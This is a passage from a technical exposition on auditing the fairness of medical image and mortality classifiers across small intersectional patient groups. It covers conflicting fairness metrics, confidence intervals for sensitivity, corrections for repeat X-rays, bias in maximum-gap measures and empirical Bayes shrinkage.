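The main advantage of measuring the worst group's error is that making the classifier worse for other patients cannot improve it. If sensitivity falls from 0.85 and 0.75 in two groups to 0.70 in both, the sensitivity gap disappears, but the classifier misses more patients in each group and the worst-group miss rate rises from 0.25 to 0.30. *MEDFAIR* cites evidence that large image models usually reach equality by getting worse for the better-served group. It recommends measuring gaps when care is rationed, such as when assigning scarce intensive care beds, because one group's gain is then another's loss. For diagnosis, it considers the worst group's performance more suitable.

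Himmelreich and colleagues propose dropping the comparison between groups. A classifier would pass if its performance reached a fixed minimum in every group. This works well if clinicians can agree on a minimum, but it allows large performance gaps between groups that meet it.

### Why the measures conflict

An auditor can't require all of these at once. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 in each of two groups of 1,000 patients, and the finding is five times as common in the first group.

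| Prevalence | Patients with the finding, flagged | Patients without it, flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 80/170 = 0.47 |
| 2% | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 16/114 = 0.14 |

The classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly but falls far short of predictive parity. Almost half of the flags in the first group are correct, compared with one in seven in the second, because the second group has fewer ill patients and more healthy ones who can be flagged by mistake.

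Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the link as a formula, where *p* is the prevalence and PPV the positive predictive value:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

To raise the second group's PPV to 0.47 while keeping its sensitivity at 0.80, the developer would have to cut its false positive rate from 0.10 to about 0.018. The classifier would then satisfy predictive parity but not equalized odds. When prevalence differs between groups, no useful classifier can satisfy both unless it produces no false positives.

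Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In data from a Florida county, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended. A high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, but Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely to get one than White defendants who did not reoffend. The score's critics and its maker each picked a measure that supported their side.

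*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result that doesn't require a threshold. Applied to X-rays, its three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that ill patients have the same average score in every group, and that healthy patients do too. All three can hold only if prevalence is equal across groups or prediction is perfect. They can all hold approximately only if one of those two cases is approximately true.

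Some researchers conclude that unequal error rates are the wrong concern. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance of rain every day in one city and 20 percent every day in another, and it rains at those rates. If nothing distinguishes the wet days in advance, no forecast could do better. Yet with a threshold of 50 percent, sensitivity is 100 percent in the first city and zero in the second.

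A classifier could behave like this if a disease is barely visible on X-rays and it relies instead on how common the disease is in each group. The sensitivity gap would then come from the limits of the images. But patients in the low-prevalence group would still wait longer for a diagnosis, so a triage audit should report the gap whatever its cause.

### Definitions for many overlapping groups

Other definitions cover many groups that can overlap, such as all Black patients, all Medicaid patients and Black Medicaid patients. These definitions differ mostly in how they treat very small groups.

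Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's size. They call this subgroup fairness and state it for false positives, where the weight is the share of all patients who belong to the group and don't have the finding. For missed disease, the equivalent condition is:

(share of all patients who are in the group and have the finding) × |group's miss rate − overall miss rate| ≤ tolerance

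In a MIMIC-CXR test set of about 37,000 images, roughly 19 positives are expected among Black patients on Medicaid. If overall sensitivity is 0.80 and the classifier misses all 19, the weighted gap is 19/37,000 × 0.80, or about 0.0004. A sensitivity gap of less than three percentage points in a group with half of all the positives would produce the same weighted gap. The classifier would pass even with a tolerance of 0.001.

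Weighting by group size limits the influence of tiny groups, because an auditor can't estimate their error rates well and could otherwise always define a group made up of exactly the patients the classifier got wrong. But Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that the weight discounts minorities, whom a fairness definition ought to protect. Himmelreich and colleagues add that it gives developers an incentive to collect less data. If accuracy is 0.15 in one group and 0.85 overall, the weighted gap is 0.007 when the group makes up 1 percent of the data and 0.14 when it makes up 20 percent, so collecting more data on the group can make the same classifier look twenty times worse.

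Foulds and colleagues remove the weight and limit the ratio between groups instead. Under their definition, differential fairness, every output and every pair of groups *i* and *j* must satisfy:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(output | group *i*) / P(output | group *j*) ≤ e^ε

An ε of zero means that all groups get each output equally often. The "80 percent rule" in US employment guidelines, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, corresponds to an ε of 0.22. The definition suits hiring better than diagnosis, because a group with more disease should get more flags. In *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019) solve this by applying the same limit to ratios of sensitivities and of false positive rates.

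If the limit holds for all cells, it also holds for the marginal groups, because each group's sensitivity is an average of its cells' sensitivities and so lies between the lowest and the highest.

Ratios of sensitivities can understate disparities when sensitivity is high. If two groups have sensitivities of 0.95 and 0.90, the ratio is 1.06 and ε is only 0.05. But their miss rates are 0.05 and 0.10, so ill patients in the second group are twice as likely to be missed, and ε for the miss rates is 0.69. For triage, the ratio of miss rates is more informative.

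*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that differential fairness, unlike other definitions, covers groups of any size. This is a real advantage if the auditor knows the true error rates. With estimated rates, a tiny cell can determine the whole result. If a cell has five positives and the classifier misses them all, its sensitivity is zero, and dividing another group's sensitivity by it is impossible. The usual remedy is to add small constants to the counts:

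smoothed sensitivity = (flagged positives + *a*) / (positives + *a* + *b*)

If *a* and *b* are both 1, the cell's sensitivity is 1/7, or 0.14, and a large group's sensitivity of 0.80 is 5.6 times as high. If both constants are 0.1, the cell's sensitivity is 0.019 and the ratio is 42. The ratio here depends more on the auditor's choice of constants than on the patients' data. Morina and colleagues also found that single estimates of ε can be unstable in practice.

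The largest gap between any group and the average has the same weakness, since a chance result in one group can determine it, and chance alone tends to increase it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the data needed to test it reliably grow in proportion to the number of groups. Their alternative depends on the worst-served fraction of groups rather than on one group. The data it needs grow at most with the square root of the number of groups, which is about 51 for 2,592 groups. However, a single badly served group may no longer stand out.

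Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, extends calibration to every group in a large collection:

|*s* − share with the finding among group members who score *s*| ≤ tolerance, for every group and score *s*

This guarantee prevents a model from giving everyone in a group the group's average score, as long as the collection includes subgroups whose true risk is higher. It covers only groups above a minimum size. Lowering that minimum from 10 percent of the population to 1 percent multiplies the training data needed by about 32, according to the team's upper bound. The result is also hard to check. If an auditor sorts the roughly 620 test images from Black patients on Medicaid into ten equal-sized bands by score, each band has about 62 images and, at 3 percent prevalence, an average of about two positives.

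*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. The method starts from a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. If the interval for a group's sensitivity gap runs from −0.55 to −0.05, the group contributes 0.05, the distance from zero to the nearest end. If it runs from −0.70 to 0.10, the group contributes nothing, because the interval includes zero. The final score is the average of these contributions over all groups.

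This prevents false findings of unfairness, but it reduces the influence of small groups, much as weighting by group size does. A score of zero can mean that the classifier is fair or that the auditor tested too few patients to detect unfairness, so a developer could lower the score by testing fewer patients.

These definitions are most useful for training a classifier or searching thousands of groups. An auditor with eight cells can list each cell's sensitivity and number of positive cases, which avoids deciding how much a small cell should count in a single score.

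### Classifiers with many labels

Chest X-ray classifiers usually report a dozen or more findings, so an audit with eight cells and 14 labels produces 112 sensitivities. Averaging across findings can hide a large gap on one of them. If the sensitivity gap is 0.02 for 12 findings and 0.40 for a thirteenth, the average gap is 0.05. Pooling the positives from all findings before computing sensitivity hides it even more if the thirteenth finding is rare, because common findings supply nearly all the cases.

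Cells also often have no positives for a finding, which makes sensitivity undefined because its denominator is zero. A cell that should contain one positive on average will have none about 37 percent of the time.

If a cell has no positive cases of a finding, its sensitivity for that finding is undefined, and how the auditor's software handles this can change the result. If the software records a sensitivity of zero, the cell becomes the worst group for every classifier. If it skips the finding, the cell's average covers a different set of diseases. Suppose a classifier's sensitivity is 0.90 for collapsed lungs and 0.40 for fractures in every cell. A cell with both findings averages 0.65, while a cell with no fractures averages 0.90, so the auditor sees a 25-point gap even though the classifier performs equally well in both cells. Averages are comparable only if they cover the same findings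 in every cell. Undefined entries should appear in the table as "no positives".

### Missed rare findings by sex, age, race and insurance

Pham and colleagues examined how the threshold affects a classifier's handling of rare findings in two collections, VinDr, from Vietnam, and MIMIC-CXR. They counted the least frequent labels in each training set as rare. VinDr's 1,500 test images had 56 positives for five rare findings, with 3 to 19 for each. MIMIC-CXR's 78,946 test images had 2,889 positives for 13 rare findings, with 48 to 454 for each.

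The team trained one type of network in five ways, some of which gave extra weight to rare findings or poorly served groups. It first set thresholds that balanced sensitivity against positive predictive value. For the fifth version, it then kept the scores and changed only the thresholds for rare findings, to maximise sensitivity in the worst group as long as at least 5 percent of flags were correct. That minimum allows up to 19 false alarms for each correct flag.

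The table gives the miss rates for rare findings in MIMIC-CXR before and after that change.

| | Original thresholds | New thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.866 | 0.741 |
| Worst sex group | 0.912 | 0.795 |
| Worst age group | 0.983 | 0.873 |
| Worst racial group | 0.945 | 0.880 |
| Worst insurance group | 0.902 | 0.819 |

The two versions had the same scores, so an audit based on AUC or any other measure of ranking would have found no difference between them, even though they would miss different numbers of patients in use. The new thresholds also tripled flags for rare findings, from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 studies. When the team required 10 percent of flags to be correct, there were only 7.1 flags per 100 studies, but the overall miss rate was 0.811.

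Whether the change made the classifier fairer depends on the measure. The worst-group miss rate fell for all four attributes, but the overall miss rate fell by more, so the gap between the two widened. The gap grew from 8 percentage points to 14 for race and from 4 to 8 for insurance. The MIMIC-CXR results have no confidence intervals, so some of this widening could be due to chance.

In the VinDr results, the average miss rate for rare findings was 0.665 with standard training, 0.471 in the fifth version, and 0.269 once that version had the new thresholds. Most of the total improvement came from three of the five findings, which the average alone doesn't show. Between the standard version and the fifth version with the new thresholds, misses fell from 17 of 19 to 3 for calcification, from 6 of 16 to none for interstitial lung disease (scarring or inflammation of the lung tissue), and from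 9 of 11 to 1 for consolidation. The miss rate for collapsed lung, which had seven positives, changed little, and the remaining finding had only three positives, too few to judge.

Pham and colleagues compared sex, age, race and insurance one at a time, so their results don't include a miss rate for Black patients on Medicaid. That rate would be hard to estimate even from their large MIMIC-CXR test set. If race, insurance and disease were unrelated, these patients would make up 1.7 percent of the positive cases. That would be about eight cases for the most common of the 13 rare findings. For the least common, it would be fewer than one on average, with a 45 percent chance of none.

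## How chance distorts error rates in small groups

Suppose a classifier truly catches 80 percent of the ill patients in a cell, and the test set contains 20 of them. Because chance affects which patients end up in the test set, about one audit in five of this same classifier will find that it flags 14 or fewer, a measured sensitivity of 0.70 or less. About another one in five will find that it flags 18 or more, a measured sensitivity of 0.90 or more.

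### The margin of error in one cell

The standard error gives the typical size of this chance variation. For sensitivity it is:

standard error = √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / positives)

If a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a group has 20 positive cases, the standard error of the measured sensitivity is √(0.16/20) = 0.089, or about nine percentage points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of positive cases, so an auditor needs four times as many to halve it.

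A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for a group's true error rate. The method for calculating it is sound if, over many repeated audits, 95 percent of the intervals contain the true rate. Statisticians call the actual percentage the method's coverage. The textbook method, the normal or Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the measured rate. It works well when a group has hundreds of positives, but badly when there are only ten.

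The formula fails most clearly when the classifier makes no errors. If it catches all ten cases in a group, the standard error is √(1 × 0/10) = 0, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00 and excludes any miss rate above zero. But a classifier that misses 26 percent of cases would still catch ten in a row about one time in twenty, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. Catching all ten therefore doesn't rule out a miss rate near 26 percent.

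In a group with ten positive cases, a classifier with a true sensitivity of 0.90 catches all ten in 35 percent of audits. Each time, the normal-approximation confidence interval shrinks to the single point 1.00 and excludes the true value, so its coverage can't exceed 65 percent.

The Wilson interval fixes this. The normal interval calculates the standard error from the measured sensitivity, which is itself unreliable. Wilson's method instead considers every possible true sensitivity, calculates the standard error each would imply, and keeps those that lie within 1.96 of these standard errors of the measured value. With *x* positives flagged out of *n*, a measured sensitivity *p* = *x*/*n*, and *z* = 1.96, the result is:

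(*x* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± *z* × √(*n* *p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4) / (*n* + *z*²)

Since *z*² is about 4, the centre of the interval is roughly the rate the auditor would get after adding two hits and two misses to the data. These four imaginary patients shift the centre a lot in a cell of five but hardly at all in a cell of 200.

| Positives flagged | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
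| 4 of 5 | 0.45 to 1.15 | 0.38 to 0.96 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| 160 of 200 | 0.74 to 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.85 |

Many researchers use the bootstrap instead. They draw cases at random from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, then recalculate the measure. They repeat this perhaps a thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. This method also fails when the classifier has missed no one. If it caught the disease in all ten patients, every new set drawn from them also has no misses, so the interval has no width.

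Simulations confirm that, in small samples, the normal interval and the bootstrap contain the true rate less often than they should. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) studied text classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same for any proportion. With fewer than 50 cases and a high true rate, the normal interval's coverage was often below 90 percent and sometimes 60 percent or lower. In *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on testing language models, its coverage was only 92.5 percent even with 100 cases. The bootstrap also fell short in both studies, while the Wilson interval performed well.

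André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, repeated the comparison with real medical image classifiers. For 19 models and 12 tasks, they fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs, treated it as the truth and drew thousands of artificial test sets from it. With ten cases, the Wilson interval for accuracy had coverage close to 95 percent, compared with 91 percent for the ordinary bootstrap and 88 percent for a version that adjusts for bias and skew. From about 25 cases on, the choice of method made little practical difference.

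Those 25 cases can be patients with or without the disease, because accuracy is measured across all patients. Sensitivity is measured only on positives, so the auditor needs 25 of them. At 3 percent prevalence, that takes more than 800 images from a single cell. Even a reliable interval can be too wide to be useful. With ten cases, the typical interval in the study by André and colleagues covered about half the scale.

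Anglin calculated how many cases are needed for a narrower interval, using a method closely related to the Wilson interval. At a sensitivity of 0.80, an auditor needs 61 positives for a margin of 10 percentage points either way, 245 for 5 points and 983 for 2.5 points. The 19 positives estimated earlier for Black patients on Medicaid are well short of the 61 needed for a 10-point margin.

Some measures, such as an average over several findings, have no Wilson formula, so the auditor has to use the bootstrap. Anglin suggests adding one artificial hit and one artificial miss before resampling, which keeps the interval from collapsing to a single point and brought coverage for simple proportions up to at least 95 percent. Resampling positives and negatives together can also leave sensitivity undefined for a rare finding, because some resamples contain no positives. Pham and colleagues resampled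 whole rows of the test set this way 200 times. One of their rare findings had three positives among 1,500 images, so about 5 percent of such resamples would contain none.

### Thirty cells in a study of intensive care deaths

*Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) reports sensitivities with Wilson intervals for groups defined by ethnicity, gender and insurance together. The study used health records rather than images, so its results don't measure how well classifiers interpret X-rays. But the records come from MIMIC-IV, the hospital database linked to MIMIC-CXR, and the groups are small, as they are in image audits.

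The team trained a neural network on 17,883 intensive care stays to predict whether the patient would die, then tested it on another 4,400 stays, 494 of which ended in death. Sensitivity here is the share of deaths that the model predicted. Combining five ethnic categories, two genders and three insurance categories gave 30 groups of 9 to 817 patients, with a median of about 45. Each group had between 1 and 101 deaths, with a median of 5.

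The team listed results for the 17 cells that had at least five deaths. The other 13 cells had 26 deaths in total, and they include both cells of Black patients on Medicaid, men and women. The published totals imply that these two cells had between three and six deaths combined. The test set of 4,400 stays therefore provides almost no information about the model's sensitivity for Black patients on Medicaid.

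The table shows five of the cells that the team did list.

| Cell | Deaths | Sensitivity | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, Medicare | 18 | 0.944 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| Black women, other insurance | 5 | 0.400 | 0.12 to 0.77 |
| White women, Medicaid | 5 | 1.000 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
| White women, Medicare | 86 | 0.709 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| "Other" men, Medicare | 26 | 1.000 | 0.87 to 1.00 |

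Al Noman and colleagues point to the first two rows as a contrast that the overall figure for Black patients, 0.805, hides. The gap of 54 percentage points is based on only 23 deaths, of which the model caught 17 of 18 in the first cell and 2 of 5 in the second. The interval for the second cell is consistent with the model missing anywhere from fewer than one in four deaths to almost nine in ten. The team calls this estimate imprecise, although the cell met the minimum of 100 patients and five deaths for its main comparison.

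The two intervals overlap only between 0.74 and 0.77, which weakly suggests a real difference. To count as evidence, the difference would have to pass a significance test that corrects for the number of cell pairs the team could have chosen to compare. Even a real difference might come from Medicare patients' age rather than their insurance.

The difference between the last two rows of the table is more certain. The model predicted all 26 deaths among "other" men on Medicare but only 61 of 86 among White women on Medicare, and there is a clear gap between the two intervals. White women on Medicaid also have a sensitivity of 1.000, but that figure is based on only five deaths, and the true value could be below 0.60. A table that gave only the sensitivities would not show that this score is less certain than the one for "other" men on Medicare.

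False positive rates are easier to estimate because most patients survive. Among women of "other" ethnicity, the rate was 0.371 for the 105 survivors on Medicare (Wilson interval 0.29 to 0.47) and 0.211 for the 90 survivors with other insurance (0.14 to 0.31). These intervals are still wide, but each is less than a third as wide as the sensitivity interval for Black women with other insurance, although all three groups have between 106 and 129 patients.

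The study also compared several methods meant to make the model fairer, and here the choice of error measure mattered more than chance. Reweighting, which makes some training records count more than others, brought the false positive rate close to zero for every ethnicity, gender and insurance group. It did so because the reweighted model rarely predicted death, which also lowered the median sensitivity for the ethnic groups to between roughly 0.15 and 0.45, compared with 0.70 to 0.96 for the original model and the other methods.

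The problem didn't show up in accuracy either. Since 89 percent of the test patients survived, a model that never predicts death would be right 89 percent of the time. An auditor who looked only at accuracy and false positives could have recommended the version that missed most of the deaths.

For its own method, the team retrained the last part of the network on equal numbers of patients from all 30 cells, and the cell results above come from that version. Retraining reduced the median false positive rate from about 0.31 to 0.23 for Medicare patients and from 0.23 to 0.18 for the other two insurance groups, while sensitivity stayed around 0.8 or higher.

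### Repeat X-rays of the same patient

The formulas so far assume that positive images are independent, but MIMIC-CXR has about 5.7 images per patient. If the classifier misses the fluid around someone's lungs on Monday's X-ray, it will probably miss it on Tuesday's too. Twenty positive images from four patients therefore contain much less information than twenty from twenty patients.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which repeated observations inflate the variance (the square of the standard error):

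design effect = 1 + ρ × (*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the average number of positive images per patient among patients with at least one. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the classifier's results are for images of the same patient. At ρ = 0, each image counts as a separate observation. At ρ = 1, the classifier catches either all of a patient's positive images or none, so each patient counts as one observation.

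Suppose a cell has 60 positive images from 12 patients, five each, and the within-patient correlation ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the 60 images give about as much information as 60/3 = 20 independent ones. If the classifier flags 48 of the 60, the ordinary Wilson interval for sensitivity is 0.68 to 0.88. With an effective sample size of 20, the interval widens to 0.58 to 0.92.

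Even that is slightly too narrow, because 12 patients are too few to measure the variation between patients well. Anglin recommends a further reduction:

effective positives = positives / design effect × (1.96/*t*)²

The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t distribution, with the number of patients minus one as its degrees of freedom. For 12 patients, *t* is 2.20, which reduces the 20 effective positives to about 16 and widens the interval to 0.56–0.93, nearly twice as wide as the ordinary interval.

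The problem is worse in the official test set of MIMIC-CXR, which has 5,159 images from only 293 patients, or almost 18 each, according to Johnson and colleagues. A radiologist reviewed a selection of reports, and the team then put every study from those patients into the test set. Patients with many X-rays had more reports that could be selected, so they are heavily represented. Even with a ρ of just 0.1, the design effect is about 2.7, and the 5,159 images provide only as much information as about 1,900 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 550.

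Auditors have to estimate ρ from their own data. A cell with a handful of patients can't provide a useful estimate, so it makes sense to pool all the positives in the test set and assume ρ is similar in every cell.

The bootstrap can account for repeat images without an estimate of ρ if the auditor resamples patients instead of images. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, a paper on statistics for radiology, describes drawing patients with replacement and keeping all the observations from each patient drawn, because a new study would recruit different patients rather than select different findings from the same ones. If Pham and colleagues had resampled rows of MIMIC-CXR instead of patients, they would have treated each patient's repeat X-rays as independent.

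In Anglin's simulations, the bootstrap that ignored repeats had a coverage of about 92 percent with three texts per person and a ρ of roughly 0.1. Successive X-rays from one hospital stay are probably more alike than these texts, which would make the shortfall larger. Resampling people, after adding one artificial person with a hit and a miss, brought coverage back to around 95 percent. With 30 texts per person and only 20 people, this method's coverage dropped to 91.7 percent, but also resampling the texts within each person raised it to 94.7 percent.

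No resampling method works well for a cell of four patients. If the classifier correctly flagged every positive image from all four, the ordinary patient bootstrap gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples, intervals based on cluster-adjusted standard errors also contain the true value less often than they should. The Wilson interval, calculated with the effective number of positives, is a better choice for such cells.

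A simpler solution is to keep one image per patient. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) chose that image at random from CheXpert, which has 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, to audit how well a classifier detects an enlarged heart in men and women. Sutariya and Petersen also kept one frontal image per patient in MIMIC-CXR, but chose among those with the most disease labels. Such images might show more advanced disease than randomly chosen ones, which could raise the measured sensitivity. For their test set, they then randomly drew 35 positives per label from each of five racial groups. Even 35 independent positives leave a wide margin, since a classifier that catches 28 of them has a 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity of 0.64 to 0.90.

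Discarding images also removes data from the groups that have the least. In *Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data*, a tutorial for radiologists, Genders, Spronk and colleagues (2012) advise choosing either the patient or the single observation as the unit of analysis, depending on the clinical decision. A triage tool has to rank every new X-ray, including the fifth from the same patient, so an audit of triage has reason to keep all the images and adjust the confidence intervals for repeated images from the same patient.

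### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Even with an interval for each cell, auditors often want one number for the whole audit, usually the gap in sensitivity between the best and worst cells. Moroianu and colleagues calculated such a gap for AUC, across groups defined by pairs of attributes. Chance errors in any of the cells can affect the gap, and they tend to widen it because it selects the cells whose results chance has raised or lowered most.

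The table assumes a perfectly fair classifier. Every group has a true sensitivity of 0.80 and 20 independent positive cases, and each entry is an average over many hypothetical audits.

| Number of cells | Highest measured sensitivity | Lowest measured sensitivity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The usual normal approximation gives 0.37 for 30 cells, which is slightly too high because sensitivity can't exceed 1. An audit of eight equally served cells will show a gap of 25 percentage points on average. The auditor would naturally look for a problem with the cell at 0.67, even though its low sensitivity is due to chance.

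Chance makes intersectional audits look worse than audits of one attribute, even when the classifier treats everyone alike. Suppose a test set has 160 positives. Splitting them by race into two groups of 80 gives an expected gap of about 0.05 between the highest and lowest error rates. Splitting them by race and insurance into four groups of 40 raises the expected gap to about 0.13, and adding income, for eight groups of 20, raises it to 0.25. The gap grows fivefold although the classifier and the patients are the same. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a larger gap alone that the single-attribute results concealed a disparity.

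Chance can make a classifier look unusually accurate or inaccurate for a small group. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compared several classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and found mostly modest differences between racial groups. But performance for Asian patients was often much better or much worse than for others, depending on the model. The study suggests the small number of positive cases as a possible reason. A flaw in how classifiers read Asian patients' X-rays would more likely have pushed the results in one direction.

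Ferrara (2026) writes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that applying the same limit on the gap in error rates to groups of every size raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones.

### Correcting a summary gap measure for chance

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six summary measures of the gaps between groups, including the highest rate minus the lowest, the ratio of the two, the largest distance from the average, and the variance across groups. In their simulations, which divided 5,000 people evenly among 5 to 150 groups, all six measures were too high on average, and the excess grew with the number of groups. Some of these measures are built into widely used software, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, which at the time didn't report their uncertainty.

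If two groups have the same true sensitivity, the true gap is zero, but any chance difference between their measured sensitivities, in either direction, makes the measured gap positive. These errors can't cancel out over repeated audits because the measured gap is never negative. With more groups, chance also spreads the measured rates further apart than the true ones.

For most of the measures, no simple formula gives the size of the excess. The variance is an exception:

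expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it:

corrected variance = measured variance − average of [sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / positives]

If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero. The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and researchers have long used it in meta-analysis to judge how much the results of separate studies truly differ.

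In the mortality study, Al Noman and colleagues give the White patients as an example of differences that a marginal result hides. Sensitivity for White men and women with Medicare or other insurance was 0.709, 0.683, 0.782 and 0.734 in the four cells, based on 86, 41, 101 and 64 deaths. The measured variance is 0.0018, but the average squared standard error is 0.0031. Chance alone would typically produce more variation than this, so the corrected variance is zero. These four sensitivities are no evidence that the model serves any of the groups worse than the others.

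False positive rates in the same four cells ranged from 0.153 to 0.230, each calculated from at least 500 survivors. The measured variance is 0.0012, and the average squared standard error is 0.0003. The corrected variance is about 0.0010, which gives a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The team's example therefore holds for false positives but not for missed deaths.

The correction is weak in the smallest cells. If the classifier catches every positive in a cell, the estimated standard error is zero, so the auditor subtracts nothing for that cell, even though it may be the noisiest. Six of the 17 cells that the mortality study lists have a sensitivity of exactly 1. Dividing by the number of positives minus one, instead of the number of positives, removes this bias on average, but it is impossible for a cell with a single positive. Repeat X-rays also make the correction too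 small unless the auditor multiplies each squared standard error by the design effect.

The corrected variance still needs an interval, and here the bootstrap causes new trouble. The measured sensitivities already differ by chance. The bootstrap treats them as the truth and adds a second round of chance variation on top. For a cell with true sensitivity μ and *n* positives, Lum and colleagues show that the variance of a resampled sensitivity is:

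2μ(1 − μ)/*n* − μ(1 − μ)/*n*²

With a true sensitivity of 0.80 and 20 positives, the chance variance of a resampled sensitivity is 0.0156, almost twice the 0.0080 from a single round of sampling. An auditor who applies the ordinary correction to each resample removes only about half of this noise, and the rest looks like a real difference between groups. The double-corrected estimator subtracts the whole amount, using each group's resampled sensitivity in place of μ.

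The team tested the three versions on simulated data with 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and the true rates were either all 0.80 or spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives the percentage of 95 percent bootstrap intervals that contained the true variance, over 1,000 repetitions.

| Group sizes | True rates | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
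|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4 | 67.6 | 94.9 |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

When the simulated classifier was perfectly fair, the first two methods produced intervals that excluded zero in all 1,000 audits, so an auditor using either method would have found disparities that did not exist.

The choice of method also changed the result on real data. The team trained a model to predict from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared its performance across five racial groups, eight age groups and their 40 combinations. The uncorrected intervals for the variance in sensitivity excluded zero for both race and age, while the double-corrected intervals included zero. The test set had over 14,000 people, but only 0.1 percent of them were in the oldest age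 group.

An auditor with eight cells can use the double correction, but with caution. All four simulations had 100 groups of at least 10 people, and a variance estimated from eight cells is much less stable. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the classifier is fair, because it may also include large variances. The variance also doesn't identify the cell where the classifier performs badly. Correcting the variance leaves the estimates for individual cells as noisy as before. Making those estimates steadier requires shrinkage, which uses data from related groups.

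## Improving small-group estimates with data from related groups

An auditor who has five positives from Black patients on Medicaid usually has many more from other Black patients and from other patients on Medicaid. Shrinkage makes use of them. The auditor pulls the cell's measured sensitivity towards a value predicted from related groups, and pulls harder when the cell has fewer positives. The result is biased if the cell truly differs from its relatives, but it changes much less from one test set to the next. Both problems add to an estimate's average squared error:

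mean squared error = bias² + variance

If the true sensitivity is 0.80, a raw estimate from five positive cases has a variance of 0.16/5 = 0.032. A bias of five percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the mean squared error, so accepting that bias to remove most of the variance makes the estimate more accurate on average.

### Empirical Bayes

The simplest version, empirical Bayes, treats the groups' true sensitivities as draws from a normal distribution and estimates that distribution from the audit data. In the form that Herlihy and colleagues derive, the estimate for each group is:

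estimate = mean + *w* × (measured sensitivity − mean)

*w* = between-group variance / (between-group variance + squared standard error)

The between-group variance measures how much the true sensitivities differ. To estimate it, the auditor subtracts the spread expected by chance from the measured spread, as in the corrected variance of Lum and colleagues.

Suppose the mean sensitivity is 0.80, the between-group standard deviation is 0.05, and the measured sensitivity in one cell is 0.40. The standard errors below use the mean sensitivity because the cell's own figure is unreliable.

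| Positives in the cell | Squared standard error | *w* | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0320 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.0080 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 0.0027 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.0008 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

When a cell has five positives, its own data get a weight of only 7 percent. If the true sensitivities follow the assumed distribution, this weighting reduces the typical error from about 18 percentage points to about 5.

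But suppose the classifier actually catches only 40 percent of ill patients in that cell. The shrunken estimate would still average 0.77, which is 37 points too high, while the raw estimate would typically be off by 22 points. No result from five positives could reveal the problem, because the shrunken estimate would be 0.74 if the classifier missed all five and 0.81 if it caught all five. Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average across groups, but it can make them much less accurate for the group that auditors most need to find.

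The interval can also be misleading. Under the same assumptions, the 95 percent range for the cell of five is 0.68 to 0.87, which is narrower than the Wilson interval of 0.12 to 0.77 for two hits out of five. Nearly all of the extra precision comes from assuming that groups are alike.

Even with 200 positives, the estimate of 0.50 lies outside the Wilson interval of 0.33 to 0.47. A true sensitivity of 0.40 would be eight standard deviations below the mean, so this result should make the auditor doubt that the standard deviation is 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the estimate from five positives would be 0.63 instead of 0.77. An auditor with eight cells has to estimate the between-group standard deviation from eight noisy sensitivities. When the estimated between-group variance is zero, as it was for sensitivity in the four groups of White patients in the mortality study, *w* is zero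 and every group gets the same estimate.

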